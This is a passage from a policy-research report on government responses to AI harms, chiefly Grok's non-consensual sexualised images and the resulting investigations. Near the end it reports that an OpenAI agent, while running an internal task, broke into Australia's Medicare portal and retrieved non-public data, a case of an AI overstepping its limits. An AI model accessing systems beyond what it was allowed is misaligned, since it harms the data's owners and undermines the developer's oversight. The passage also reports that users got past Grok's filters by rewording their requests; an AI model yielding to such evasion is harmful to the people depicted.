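Governments may also respond faster when the person offended is powerful. Three of the four fast cases involved a president or prime minister, and two of those came shortly before a vote. The women in Grok's pictures and the girls in Almendralejo had no comparable power to get officials' attention. Cruise, the fourth fast case, is an exception, but it needed a permit to operate and most AI companies do not, so it can't rule out this explanation on its own.

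Seven cases are too few to choose between these explanations. Each of the four explanations can apply or not apply to a case, which gives 16 possible combinations, and the cases cover only four. Three of the fast cases share the same combination, so they are closer to one observation than three. The countries also differ in their courts, politics and tolerance of censorship, and another researcher might judge several entries in the table differently.

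A better test would examine how one authority handled many failures, including those it ignored. A researcher could use California's robotaxi records to compare collisions of similar severity and see whether the DMV acted sooner on the ones that made the news.

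## Does harm to children speed governments up?

Governments can respond fast even when no children are harmed. New Hampshire and California each acted against a company within about three weeks in such cases. Harm to children could still make a fast response more likely. This idea combines the claims that the public supports regulation more strongly when the victims are children, that politicians of different parties then vote together for it, and that officials act sooner. The evidence is weakest for the last claim.

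### What polls can show

Campaigners for American AI laws cite a nine-to-one margin from a survey of 2,000 voters. The Institute for Family Studies, an advocacy and research group, described the survey in *Americans Want AI Safeguards by a 9 to 1 Margin*. The pollsters asked voters whether protecting children from AI or helping the technology industry grow mattered more. They reported in Deseret News (2025) that 89% of Trump voters and 95% of Harris voters put children first.

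The wording of the poll question makes this result hard to interpret. In one version, the alternative to protecting children was "preventing states from passing their own AI laws", which few voters are likely to care about as much. The pollsters also didn't ask about the same safeguards for adults, so the margin doesn't show how much the mention of children added. It may not have added much. In Boston University's *Big margins support protections against AI-powered "deepfakes" on social media, survey finds* (2025), 84% of Americans agreed that the law should protect people from unauthorised use of their voice and likeness, even though the question did not mention children.

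In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented AI policies and asked which they preferred, varying the policies' features at random to isolate the effect of each. People chose policies aimed at safety over those aimed at innovation by 12 percentage points, about four times the effect of whether a government or a company was in charge. But the policies concerned workplaces, policing and warfare, and none mentioned children.

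Stories about child victims may raise support for AI regulation by making AI seem riskier. Lundgren and Tallberg found the strongest preference for safety among people who considered AI risky, and *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found that perceived risk predicted support for regulation in a 2023 American survey. The effect of child victims is a guess, because no published experiment on AI regulation appears to have varied the victim's age. A simple experiment would give people the same report of a fake nude, with a victim of 14 or 24, and ask whether the government should suspend the tool at once.

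### Experiments outside AI

In the closest experiment, *Driving Public Support*, Socia (2022) asked 1,000 American adults about a proposed law against using a hand-held phone while driving. Some read about an unnamed law, while others read that it was named after a pedestrian killed by a distracted driver. Socia varied whether the victim was a child or an adult, black or white, and male or female.

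Naming the law after a victim multiplied the odds of strong support by 1.61. The victim's age did not significantly affect support for the law or the punishment people wanted.

This is evidence against the common assumption about children, but it isn't decisive. Each of the nine versions had only about 110 readers, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points between a child and an adult. Socia also deliberately avoided sexual crimes because people react so strongly to them, but among AI harms, a child's age seems most likely to matter for sexual images.

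Other experiments tested the effect of a victim's story without varying age. UTEP's *Why Laws Named After Tragedies Win Public Support* describes a series in which more than 670 participants voted on a bill after reading it with or without a victim's name and story. PsyPost's *The psychological power of naming legislation after victims* gives more detail on the first experiment, in which 112 students read a real bill to restrict solitary confinement in juvenile detention. Half also read about Rosemary, a teenager who had died by suicide, and this group was more likely to support the bill. Both versions of the bill were about young people, so the extra support came from Rosemary's story and not from her age.

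People respond more strongly to one particular person than to a large anonymous group, which psychologists call the identifiable victim effect. *Compassion Fade* (2014) describes a study in which people felt more distress over one sick child than over eight who needed the same total sum for treatment.

Later results on charitable giving are mixed. *The elusive power of the individual victim* (2018) reports that donations and support for a policy did not differ between appeals about one victim and appeals about many. In *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (2024), a picture of a child made people more emotional but not more willing to donate. Officials may well react the same way, becoming distressed without issuing an order.

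### American laws named after victims

American laws named after victims are less often about children than their reputation suggests. Perhaps the best known is Megan's Law, named after a murdered seven-year-old. But Fanarraga (2020), in *What's in a Name?*, found 47 such federal laws passed between 1990 and 2019, named after 63 people, and the median age of the victims was 20.

Fanarraga concluded that lawmakers mostly used victims' names to pass measures they already wanted. According to Socia, who cites the same research, more than half of these named laws failed at first and passed only after their sponsors reintroduced them with a victim's name. This fits Kingdon's account of policy entrepreneurs.

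The dates in Fanarraga's paper don't suggest that a child's death reliably brings a quick law. Two teenagers died in 1996 and 1999 after someone put the drug GHB in their drinks, and Congress passed a law named after them in 2000. Caroline Pryce Walker died of cancer at nine in 1999. Congress did not pass the childhood-cancer law named after her until 2008, although her mother was in the House of Representatives. The paper lists only laws that passed, so it can't show how many bills named after children failed.

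### Votes across parties

Few politicians in either party want to vote against a bill on sexual deepfakes, whether the victims are children or adults. The strongest evidence comes from two votes. In April 2025 the House passed the Take It Down Act by 409 votes to 2. Two teenage girls had campaigned for the Act, but it protects adults as well. The Senate was just as united on the DEFIANCE Act, which followed fake images of an adult, Taylor Swift.

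On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Child safety was a factor in this case. Senator Ted Cruz, who supported the ban, had agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a fellow Republican, to shorten the ban and exempt laws on child safety. But the exemption protected only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn abandoned the deal, arguing that it would still let technology companies exploit children.

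Senators agreed less than the margin suggests, since even Cruz voted to remove the ban once it was certain to lose. Many state officials opposed the ban because it would have taken away their powers. The public also seems to have had doubts that didn't depend on concern for children. According to Deseret News, a poll that June found Americans against the ban by three to one.

Neither vote came quickly or restrained a company immediately. The House passed the Take It Down Act 18 months after the school cases that prompted it. The Senate vote left states free to pass laws, as California did that October with its rules on companion chatbots.

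### What happened to the child-safety exemption

President Trump returned to the issue in December 2025 with an executive order. In it, he directed officials to draft a recommendation that Congress override state AI laws, but to leave out laws that protect children. The administration had evidently concluded that such laws were politically difficult to attack.

The exemption gave state legislators less protection than it seemed to. In 2026 the White House opposed AI bills in Florida and Utah that would have required safeguards for minors, including a duty for AI companies to publish child-safety plans, according to Claire Newsom in *American Voters Support State-Level AI Regulation*. The order limited only what the administration could ask Congress to override, so the administration could still lobby against bills in state legislatures. A duty to publish safety plans can also count as child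 protection or as general AI regulation, depending on who describes it.

Framing a bill as child protection did not stop the White House from opposing it, despite considerable support for such rules among its own voters. In a survey Newsom reports, 77% of Trump voters and 82% of Harris voters wanted technology companies to be liable for harm to children. A poll in five Republican-leaning states, reported by The Washington Stand, found that Republican voters were more likely to support candidates who protect children from AI. The Institute for Family Studies accused the administration of pushing for deregulated AI "at the expense of child safety". The institute wanted these laws and ran some of the polls, so its figures may be too high.

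### How many Grok images showed children

The Grok scandal lets us compare what officials emphasised with what the images showed. In Bouchaud's sample of 20,000 images, an AI model classified 2%, or about 400, as showing someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. That widely quoted figure includes clothed children and some 18-year-olds, who are adults. Bouchaud checked these images by hand and found that 30, or 0.15% of the sample, showed young women or girls in minimal attire, mostly bikinis or transparent clothes.

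Abuse can be serious even when the number of cases is small. Some of the images Bouchaud found showed children under five. In most of the other examples, a teenager had posted a picture of herself with a harmless request, such as to be shown as a ballerina, and men had then told Grok to undress her or put her in a sexual pose.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate found a higher share. Its AI tool classified 101 images (0.5%) in its own sample as sexualised pictures of likely children, which gave an estimated total of 23,338, according to a table reproduced by The Decoder. Because the estimate rests on only 101 images, the true number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000 from chance alone, and mistakes by the tool could widen that range. By the Center's count, likely children appeared in 0.8% of the sexualised images.

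People have sometimes overstated this estimate. Vergnolle wrote that Grok produced "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material (CSAM), but the figure is a central estimate, not a minimum. Some of the images also might not meet a criminal definition of CSAM, because the Center's definition of a sexualised image included swimwear.

In Australia, Hendrix and Jahangir reported that complaints to the online-safety regulator, eSafety, mostly involved adults. The regulator's internal briefs cast some doubt on that. According to eSafety's *Unlawful Material Codes and Standards* (2026), its image-abuse team received three complaints about Grok between 2 and 6 January, while its illegal-content team received 18 between late November and 15 January. The second team handles several kinds of illegal material, so those 18 complaints were not necessarily about children. With only 21 complaints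 in all, neither account is strong evidence of what Grok produced.

Australian officials emphasised children although the illegal-content team had seen no Grok images that met its legal threshold. In a public statement, eSafety said it was concerned about images that might sexualise or exploit people, "particularly children". The Nightly's *Australia's eSafety Commissioner 'deeply concerned' by sexual images created by Grok* reports that a spokesman for the communications minister used almost the same phrase.

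### Did governments that emphasised children act sooner?

Officials in other countries differed in how much they emphasised children. The table compares their early statements with the dates of official steps. The statements come from Hendrix and Jahangir and from Chan (2026), *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*. Days are again counted from the Reuters report of 3 January.

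| Government | Victims or material mentioned | First step | Block of Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Women | Day −1 | None |
| Malaysia | "Women and minors" | Day 0 | Day 8 |
| Britain | "Women and girls" | Day 2 | None |
| European Commission | Explicit sexual content, some of it "child-like" | Day 5 | None |
| Indonesia | Citizens, through non-consensual deepfakes | Day 7 | Day 7 |
| Canada | Women and young people | Day 12 | None |
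| US Department of Justice | Child sexual abuse material | None by day 13 | None |

Governments that emphasised children did not act sooner. India described obscene images of women, though its notice also cited a law on sexual offences against children. The US Department of Justice spoke only of child abuse material and took no known step against X. Indonesia's minister cited human rights, dignity and citizens' security to justify the first block.

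Public statements are only a rough guide to motives, and all of these governments knew that some of the images showed minors, so we can't tell from this comparison what they would have done if every victim had been an adult. The sulfanilamide deaths present the same problem. The Grok reports of May 2025, which described women, are the closest case, but there were far fewer images then, so the lack of any order may have had little to do with the victims' ages.

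### How images of children change the legal case

Harm to children may speed governments up more because of the law than because of public sympathy. To show that an intimate image of an adult is illegal, an authority usually has to establish that the person did not consent. A company can reply that the person agreed, that it could not have known, or that nobody real appears in the picture. These defences work poorly for a sexual image of a child, because a child can't legally consent to one and, in Britain and many other countries, the image is illegal even if AI invented the child.

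American federal law is more complicated. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-made sexual images that involved no real child, so prosecutors generally have to rely on obscenity law when an image is wholly invented. An altered photograph of a real child is easier to prosecute, but it must still show sexually explicit conduct, and an ordinary bikini picture usually does not.

Australia is the clearest example of how harm to children changes what a regulator can do. Its regulator, eSafety, can ask for the removal of a particular intimate image of an adult, but it cannot use its rules on companies' systems against systemic abuse of adults. Those rules cover child sexual exploitation and certain other extreme material. eSafety opened its investigation of xAI in January because of reports that Grok might have produced child exploitation material.

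Some of those reports came from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against child abuse online. Its *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026) describes topless pictures of girls that its researchers found on a dark-web forum, where users said Grok had made them. A small number of images of children therefore helped give the regulator a legal reason to examine a service whose sexualised images mostly showed adults.

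The same route had already worked against nudification sites. In September 2025 eSafety formally warned a company whose two sites drew about 100,000 views a month from Australia. The sites offered to nudify "any girl" and could produce "young" and "adult" images. eSafety found that they lacked safeguards against child exploitation material, and the company then withdrew certain services from Australia. The girls in Almendralejo were also children, but Spain's data-protection agency fined one person who had shared the pictures. eSafety, by contrast, had a rule that made the tool's supplier responsible for preventing child abuse material.

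More governments are writing rules to protect children from manipulated content. In *Beyond Falsehoods 2026*, Abbas, Chesterman and Putra (2026) counted 10 laws that protected minors from false or harmful online information in 2017, 26 by 2022 and 116 by 2025. Regulation of false content in general grew more slowly, with measures aimed at people who create it rising from 54 to 277 over the same period. Some of the child-protection laws deal with older problems such as cyberbullying, so they won't all help with a chatbot. Still, an authority is now more likely to have a law it can use when an AI product harms a child.

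Even with such a law, officials have to decide whether the person looks like a child and whether the picture is sexual enough, and they may have to examine the company's safeguards. Vergnolle describes child abuse material as the content whose illegality is "least in doubt", but the European Commission's case against X was still open after 311 days because it depends on how X managed its risks.

### Does the focus on children leave women out?

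One objection to emphasising children is that it can produce rules that do little for the adult women who appear in most sexual deepfakes. Women made up most of the people in minimal attire in Bouchaud's sample, and very few of them were visibly under age. A company could obey a ban on sexual images of children by making its tool refuse young-looking faces, but still let users undress adults in images.

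Critics also worry that governments will respond with age checks for everybody. Australian rules that took effect in March 2026 require the AI services most likely to produce pornography to verify that users are adults, for example by checking photo identification or estimating age from a face. Such a check could stop a 15-year-old boy from using a nudification site, but a 30-year-old man could pass it and upload a colleague's photograph. eSafety acknowledges that the rules limit children's access to explicit images of adults but don't stop anyone from generating them. Abbas and colleagues list Brazil, Indonesia and Britain among other countries that have moved towards age checks or limits on children's use of social media, and note that Belgium's plans raised privacy concerns.

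Supporters can reply that action to protect children can also help adults. When the Australian nudification services closed, nobody there could use them on women either. Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* suggests that political pressure over children could also draw attention to other dangers from AI. Whether adults benefit depends on the remedy. Withdrawing a tool or testing it for all non-consensual images protects people of any age, while an age check or a filter for young faces protects only children.

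Voters don't seem to insist on the narrower remedies. The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Survey on Canadians' Preference for Social Media Age Verification Policies* (2026), which surveyed 1,306 Canadians in May 2026, found the strongest support for measures that placed duties on platforms rather than users. But age limits are also popular in the United States, where 56% of adults supported banning children under 16 from social media and 21% opposed it (Pew Research Center, 2026). A government that wants to look responsive can therefore choose an age limit, even when the scandal was about a tool that undressed adult women.

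## What fast action changed

Five weeks after X said it had stopped Grok from putting real people into revealing clothing, Grok was still making such pictures for users. Fontana and colleagues found them in public conversations on X between 19 February and 27 March 2026. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had provisionally accepted X's assurances and lifted their blocks, and several governments had opened investigations.

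### How often Grok still complied

Fontana and colleagues used ten of their own accounts to visit the page that lists Grok's replies, at random times each day. Each visit returned about twenty recent conversations, and over five weeks they collected a roughly random sample of 2,039,067. Grok had made an image in 51,477 of these, and the researchers could still retrieve the images for 50,041.

An AI model then searched for cases where a user explicitly asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok complied. It compared the request, the original photograph and Grok's version, and flagged 2,643 conversations. In a test against human judgement, the model missed very few real cases but raised many false alarms, so one person checked every flagged conversation. That left 1,526 conversations, or 3.05% of the 50,041. In 57 of them, the user claimed to be the person in the picture and may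 have consented. Without those, the rate is 2.94%.

The missing pictures are a larger source of doubt than those 57 cases, because X or its users may have deleted some of the pictures for being abusive. If all 1,436 missing pictures were abusive, the rate would be just under 6%, though that is an extreme assumption.

The confirmed cases came from 839 accounts, and the nine most active accounts produced a fifth of the cases. X had restricted image generation to paying subscribers in January, so it probably had billing details for most of the account holders.

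The requests also suggest how users got around X's new limits. "Put her in a bikini" was a typical instruction in January, but only 5.2% of the confirmed cases in the later sample asked for swimwear. Users more often asked Grok to open a shirt, make a dress transparent or swap an outfit for a bunny costume. A keyword filter would miss many of these requests, because the harm often depends on both the photograph and the request.

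### Why the 3% is not a measure of progress

Fontana and colleagues' 3% can't be compared directly with the January estimates, in which between 41% and 65% of Grok's images were sexualised. The January researchers counted sexualised pictures whether or not they showed a real person, while Fontana and colleagues counted only conversations in which someone explicitly asked for a sexualised picture of a real person. The gap between the figures therefore doesn't show that X's changes cut the abuse by more than nine-tenths.

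Even when two rates are measured in the same way, comparing them can miss a fall in the number of abusive images. Suppose Grok made 100,000 images a day in early January, 3,000 of them abusive, and 20,000 a day in March, 600 of them abusive. The rate is 3% both times, although the number of abusive images has fallen by four-fifths. X probably caused this kind of effect when it limited access to paying subscribers, since that cut the total number of images.

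To measure what X's changes achieved, researchers would need the number of abusive pictures before and after them, and an estimate of how far the craze would have faded anyway. Fontana and colleagues had no data from before the changes, and they say they can't tell whether abuse rose or fell. They lacked that data partly because X refused the request they made in late 2025 for access to public data on Grok, under a Digital Services Act provision meant for research on systemic risks.

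The New York Times counted Grok's images before and after the first restriction and found significantly fewer afterwards. X's changes therefore probably prevented a lot of abuse, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

Later reports add little to the measurement. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June, Wired found Grok's website still hosting dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician. Some of these images may have predated the restrictions.

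### What happened on deepfake forums

Better data exist for an earlier shock. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025) followed three websites from November 2024 to September 2025. One was 4chan, an anonymous message board, and they left the other two unnamed to avoid sending visitors there. The US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April 2025, and the deepfake site MrDeepFakes closed a week later, on 5 May. The researchers treated the two events as one shock because they were too close together to separate their effects.

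If the researchers had only compared post counts before and after the shock, they could have mistaken a site's ordinary growth for an effect of the shock. So for each deepfake section, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of the same site's other pornographic sections. They chose the weights so that the mix closely followed the deepfake section's weekly activity before the shock. They then used the mix to estimate what would have happened afterwards without the shock, and treated any gap between the estimate and the real count as the apparent effect. They repeated the exercise on the other sections to see whether gaps as striking appeared where no effect was expected.

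| Section | Extra posts per week | Extra newly active contributors per week |
|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | 737 | 111 |
| Website B, AI-generated | 103 | 11 |
| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294 | Unknown, as users are anonymous |

Activity rose in all three sections, and each departed more sharply from its earlier pattern than any comparison section did. The statistical evidence is weakest for 4chan, which had so few comparison sections that it had a one-in-ten chance of ranking first by luck. Two other sections on Website B, for "fakes" and celebrities, showed no significant change.

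The 4chan section was not only for deepfakes, so Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read 1,000 of its opening posts and found that 86% asked for a deepfake. The targets were often girlfriends, wives, co-workers or classmates.

Displacement means that people who lose one outlet move to another, so harm decreases on the closed site and increases elsewhere. A regulator who watched only MrDeepFakes would have seen a complete success. But displacement alone may not explain the rise. MrDeepFakes averaged about 134 posts a week over its seven-year life (48,734 in total), and Website A alone gained more than five times that weekly average. Unless MrDeepFakes was much busier towards the end, some of the new activity was probably growth.

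The timing is also consistent with other causes. Website A's rise began in March, before either American event and around the time of a compliance deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act. An outage kept 4chan offline until three days before the House vote. The study ended before the Take It Down Act's 48-hour removal duty began in May 2026, so it covers only the law's passage and its first months as a criminal statute, and enforced removals might work better.

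X's restrictions could have displaced abuse too, perhaps to Grok's own app or to nudification sites. Fontana and colleagues could not detect this from public posts on X. Casual users seem less likely to have moved. Of the 839 accounts in the sample, 669 had only one confirmed case, and someone who tried a public reply once may not bother to find a specialist forum. The 170 repeat users, who accounted for 56% of the cases, had shown more determination.

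### Where the investigations stand

When Ofcom opened its investigation of X on 12 January, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that victims "will not accept any delay", according to Roch Valley Radio's *Ofcom investigating X*. Ofcom's latest full update came 275 days later, on 14 October. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported that the case was entering a new phase, in which Ofcom would decide whether X had met its duties.

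Ofcom wrote on its case page that it was still gathering evidence and had not yet determined whether it had reasonable grounds to believe X had broken the law. That step comes before even a provisional notice. Ofcom planned another update before the end of the year.

Ofcom narrowed the case in October. It had found that users who had not proved they were adults could still access some pornography on X, and X fixed this as soon as Ofcom raised it. Ofcom then set aside the duties that protect children from seeing harmful material, without deciding whether X had breached them. Sexual images of children are still part of the case because they fall under the duties on illegal content.

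The fault with age checks was not directly related to the Grok reports that had prompted the investigation. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom had announced a "behavioural audit" of Grok on 17 February, in which its researchers would test the chatbot in February and March with accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled. The October case page gives no results from this audit. The News International mentions findings that Grok still sexualised people after users said those people had not consented, but attributes them to Reuters, whose journalists had run their own tests in January. Ofcom's audit covered much the same weeks as the sample that Fontana and colleagues collected, so its results would be a valuable check on theirs.

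The other cases that opened early in the year have produced few known results.

| Authority | Case opened | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, Britain | 12 January | No provisional notice by 14 October |
| European Commission | 26 January | Still pending on 3 December |
| Data Protection Commission, Ireland | 17 February | No outcome confirmed |
| Paris prosecutors | 2 January | No outcome confirmed |
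| Three agencies, Brazil | Recommendation on 20 January | Order on 11 February, with a threat of daily fines; later outcome unconfirmed |
| Privacy Commissioner, Canada | 15 January | Found a breach in June, but could not issue orders |
| Attorney General, California | 14 January | No outcome confirmed |

Brazil's order is the only one in the table confirmed as binding. Fontana and colleagues began collecting data eight days after it, but their 3% figure is worldwide, so it can't show whether X treated Brazilians better than anyone else.

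### Fines and blocking orders in Britain

By 6 October, Ofcom had imposed 31 fines worth more than £7 million on 11 providers under the Online Safety Act. Only two providers had paid, and their payments totalled £135,000, less than 2% of the amount due. These figures come from *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee.

Most of the companies Ofcom had pursued were small and based overseas. If a company has assets in Britain, Ofcom can get a court judgment and send bailiffs. Otherwise, it must find people or property abroad and persuade a foreign court to recognise the British judgment. Some companies have incorporated in places that disclose little about their owners. Griffiths expects larger firms to pay more often, so the poor record so far is weak evidence of whether X would pay a fine.

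Ofcom can ask a court to block a site only while the company is still breaking its duties. In September Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for ignoring a demand for information, and the site introduced the checks. If a company in that position refused to pay, Ofcom could not use a blocking order to collect the fine.

To get a temporary order in an urgent case, Ofcom must show that a company is probably breaking its duties and that the danger is too serious to wait for the full investigation. Griffiths says this takes about as much evidence as a permanent order, which largely defeats the purpose of a temporary one.

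He suggested that Parliament could lower this test, so that in urgent cases Ofcom could apply to the court once it had grounds to suspect a breach. He also suggested letting Ofcom seek an order against a site that had withdrawn from Britain but could easily return, and making clear that one order can expand to cover copies of a site. The last change would deal with blocked sites that reappear at new addresses.

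Even then, a court would control the process, which Griffiths concedes would not be particularly fast. He therefore raised the larger change of letting Ofcom itself require a company to take interim action when there is an urgent risk of serious harm. Italy's data-protection authority used such a power against Replika and ChatGPT in 2023.

### What a faster order would cost

Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, defended the regulator's pace before MPs on 20 October. In the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), he asked, "What did Grok actually do with nudification?" and said Ofcom had not known until it investigated. He said Ofcom would not take "stupid" risks with important legal cases. The companies can fight back in court. Meta had sued Ofcom three times, and that week two Ofcom lawyers faced 50 from Meta, TikTok and X.

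A full hearing makes a decision more accurate and harder to overturn. It also protects users as well as the company, because most posts on X are lawful and a mistaken block would silence millions of people. A government could also use a quick blocking power to silence its critics.

These are strong reasons to hear X before fining it or blocking the whole site, but weaker reasons to let one feature run during the hearing. Wrongly telling X to stop editing photographs of real people for a month would have deprived users of a picture tool for that month. That harm is smaller than the harm of wrongly waiting, because women could not recall images that had already spread. Officials could also see what Grok was posting without knowing how it worked.

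An interim power of this kind would still need limits. Parliament could follow Italy in requiring the authority's board to ratify an emergency order. It could also add a right to a quick appeal and confine the power to particular features, so that Ofcom could switch off an image editor without affecting the rest of the site.

The power to make an immediate order would probably have mattered more after X first restricted Grok than before. Grok was posting about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, on the New York Times's figures, when Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, and X first restricted the tool within four days. An immediate order might have prevented some of the images from those days, but only those involving users in Britain, unless X had chosen to apply it everywhere. X's promise of 14 January was voluntary, and Reuters found that Grok's output continued to break it, as did Fontana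 and colleagues. With an order in place, Ofcom could have punished each failure as a breach without first completing its investigation of X's risk assessments.

### Did the threat or the action move X?

Judging by the dates, X responded mostly to the threat of government action. It first restricted Grok before any country had blocked it. The blocks may have contributed to X's larger change on 14 January, and Indonesia's block came before X made written commitments to the country's minister. In Britain, X fixed its age checks without an order or even a provisional finding.

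But X was also responding to newspapers that were testing Grok, victims who could sue, and app stores that could remove it. By June, SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, had estimated Grok-related legal risks at more than €460 million in the filing for its stock-market listing, according to Clubic. That is nearly four times the fine the European Commission imposed on X in 2025.

A threat also has to be enforceable. Ofcom had an open case against X and formal powers to demand evidence and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. Small overseas sites face the same maximum percentage, but many have ignored their fines because they have little in Britain to lose.

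X most readily made changes it could define and check. Musk's company also blocked users with British internet addresses from viewing, making or sharing pornography in the Grok app, according to Punto Informatico's *Contenuti illegali su X*, although a virtual private network gets around this. Stopping every sexualised edit of a real person is much harder, because users keep finding new ways to ask.

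X's promises about terrorist and hateful posts, which are separate from the Grok case, had a similar result. In May Ofcom (2026) accepted X's offer to submit performance data every quarter for a year. X promised to take no more than 24 hours on average to review posts that British users reported, and to review at least 85% of them within 48 hours. Its first report showed that it had met both targets. According to Punto Informatico, Ofcom still doubted that X's tools were removing illegal material effectively, because the same content seemed to be reappearing.

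## How governments responded to frontier-model failures in 2026

On 19 June 2026, an AI agent OpenAI was running internally broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Australians found out 97 days later, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech to the United Nations, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026). Unlike Grok's pictures, which were public, the evidence of this breach was in OpenAI's own records, and the company took weeks to notice it.

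An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. The agents in the 2026 incidents ran on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. The first-response and binding-restraint lags start when the news breaks, so the disclosure delay, the time from the failure to the news, must be measured separately.

### Where the 97 days went

On 23 November the Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranged them into a timeline. The dates below are in Australian time. American reports put the breach on 18 June because of the time difference.

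| Period | Dates | Days | Who knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record | 19 June to 12 August | 54 | Apparently nobody |
| Internal record to email | 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI |
| Email to prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 | OpenAI, and Services Australia from 11 September |
| Prime minister's office to publicity | 19 to 24 September | 5 | OpenAI and senior officials |

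OpenAI had given the agent a task about medical spending, and the agent got into the portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. The company found this only when it searched back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It had recorded the breach by 12 August, possibly a little earlier, so the split between the first two periods is approximate.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, explained the next 29 days to a parliamentary committee on 6 October. The company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to the people affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Kwon said OpenAI had since learned that it was better to tell them early, even with partial information. He also agreed that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, might never have discovered the breach by itself.

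The email reached a Services Australia inbox for public tips at 2.42 in the morning. It described a "security vulnerability" and said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient-level records. Staff first saw it almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute, set up to monitor AI risks, learned of the vulnerability nine days after the email arrived.

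The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, conducted by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government's incident procedures worked for malicious attacks but not for identifying a new kind of event like this one. Because officials were unsure whether the breach was novel, they did not consider its policy or regulatory implications early on.

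Even so, 83 of the 97 days, or 86% of the delay, had passed before the government had any notice at all.

### What Australia did next

The Australian government broke the news of the breach itself, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). The tabled messages show government staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before Canberra was ready. A government that chooses when the story breaks can prepare its first steps beforehand, which makes its response look faster when measured from the announcement.

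By 25 September ministers were discussing a possible law-enforcement response and mandatory reporting under AI laws planned for 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Kwon then flew from the United States for the hearing on 6 October, the earliest dated step that went beyond comment and involved the company directly. By then the government had also set up a taskforce and the rapid review. Australia's first-response lag was therefore at most 12 days.

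On 10 November, 47 days after the news broke, Albanese announced a plan for a dedicated AI safety regulator. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the regulator could penalise companies that break mandatory safety and security duties, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported that the rules would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia and would cover "misaligned behavior", meaning conduct that conflicts with the developer's intentions. The government had not yet set the size of the penalties.

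None of this obliged OpenAI to do anything. By 5 December, 72 days after the news, Australia had announced no order against the company, so the lag before any binding restraint is at least that long.

Australia had no obvious offence to charge OpenAI with. In October the government was still considering whether the breach had broken any law, and on 10 November Albanese did not answer directly when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges on a technicality. Hacking laws generally require prosecutors to prove that a person intended to gain access they knew was unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the agent to enter the portal. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said a company should not be able to argue that it "didn't know the computer was loaded".

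The rapid review suggested one way around this, a new "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit it if a model it had developed caused harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone intended the break-in. Australia and Britain already use offences of this kind against corporate bribery.

Albanese had been moving towards AI regulation before he knew of the breach. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* set out the earlier policy of relying on existing laws and regulators, with advice from the AI Safety Institute. On 15 July, 57 days before OpenAI's email, he announced an AI office in his own department and an end to the case-by-case approach. FBC News' *'Just more bureaucracy'* (2026) reported that the opposition attacked the plan as added bureaucracy. Australia therefore already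 had a policy under way when he learned of the breach, as Kingdon would have expected. The duty to give the government prompt notice addresses OpenAI's conduct so directly that ministers probably gave it more weight because of the breach, much as the 1937 poisonings seem to have changed the American drug bill.

Until the new law exists, the government can mainly change its own conduct. It accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and said it had begun to carry them out. The review also advised agencies to retire old systems and connect fewer of them to the internet. These steps are sensible and would help against human hackers too, but like the school-security spending after Columbine, they don't address other causes, in this case OpenAI's testing.

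The review said Australia has little leverage over companies based elsewhere. It recommended encouraging AI firms to bring research, training and safety work to Australia "in order to maximise leverage". Ofcom's unpaid fines show why that might matter. The Straits Times also reported closer scrutiny of approvals for data centres. If developers want to build them in Australia, the government would have leverage similar to what permits gave California over Cruise. But a government that badly wants the investment may hesitate to use that leverage.

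### Hugging Face and the American response

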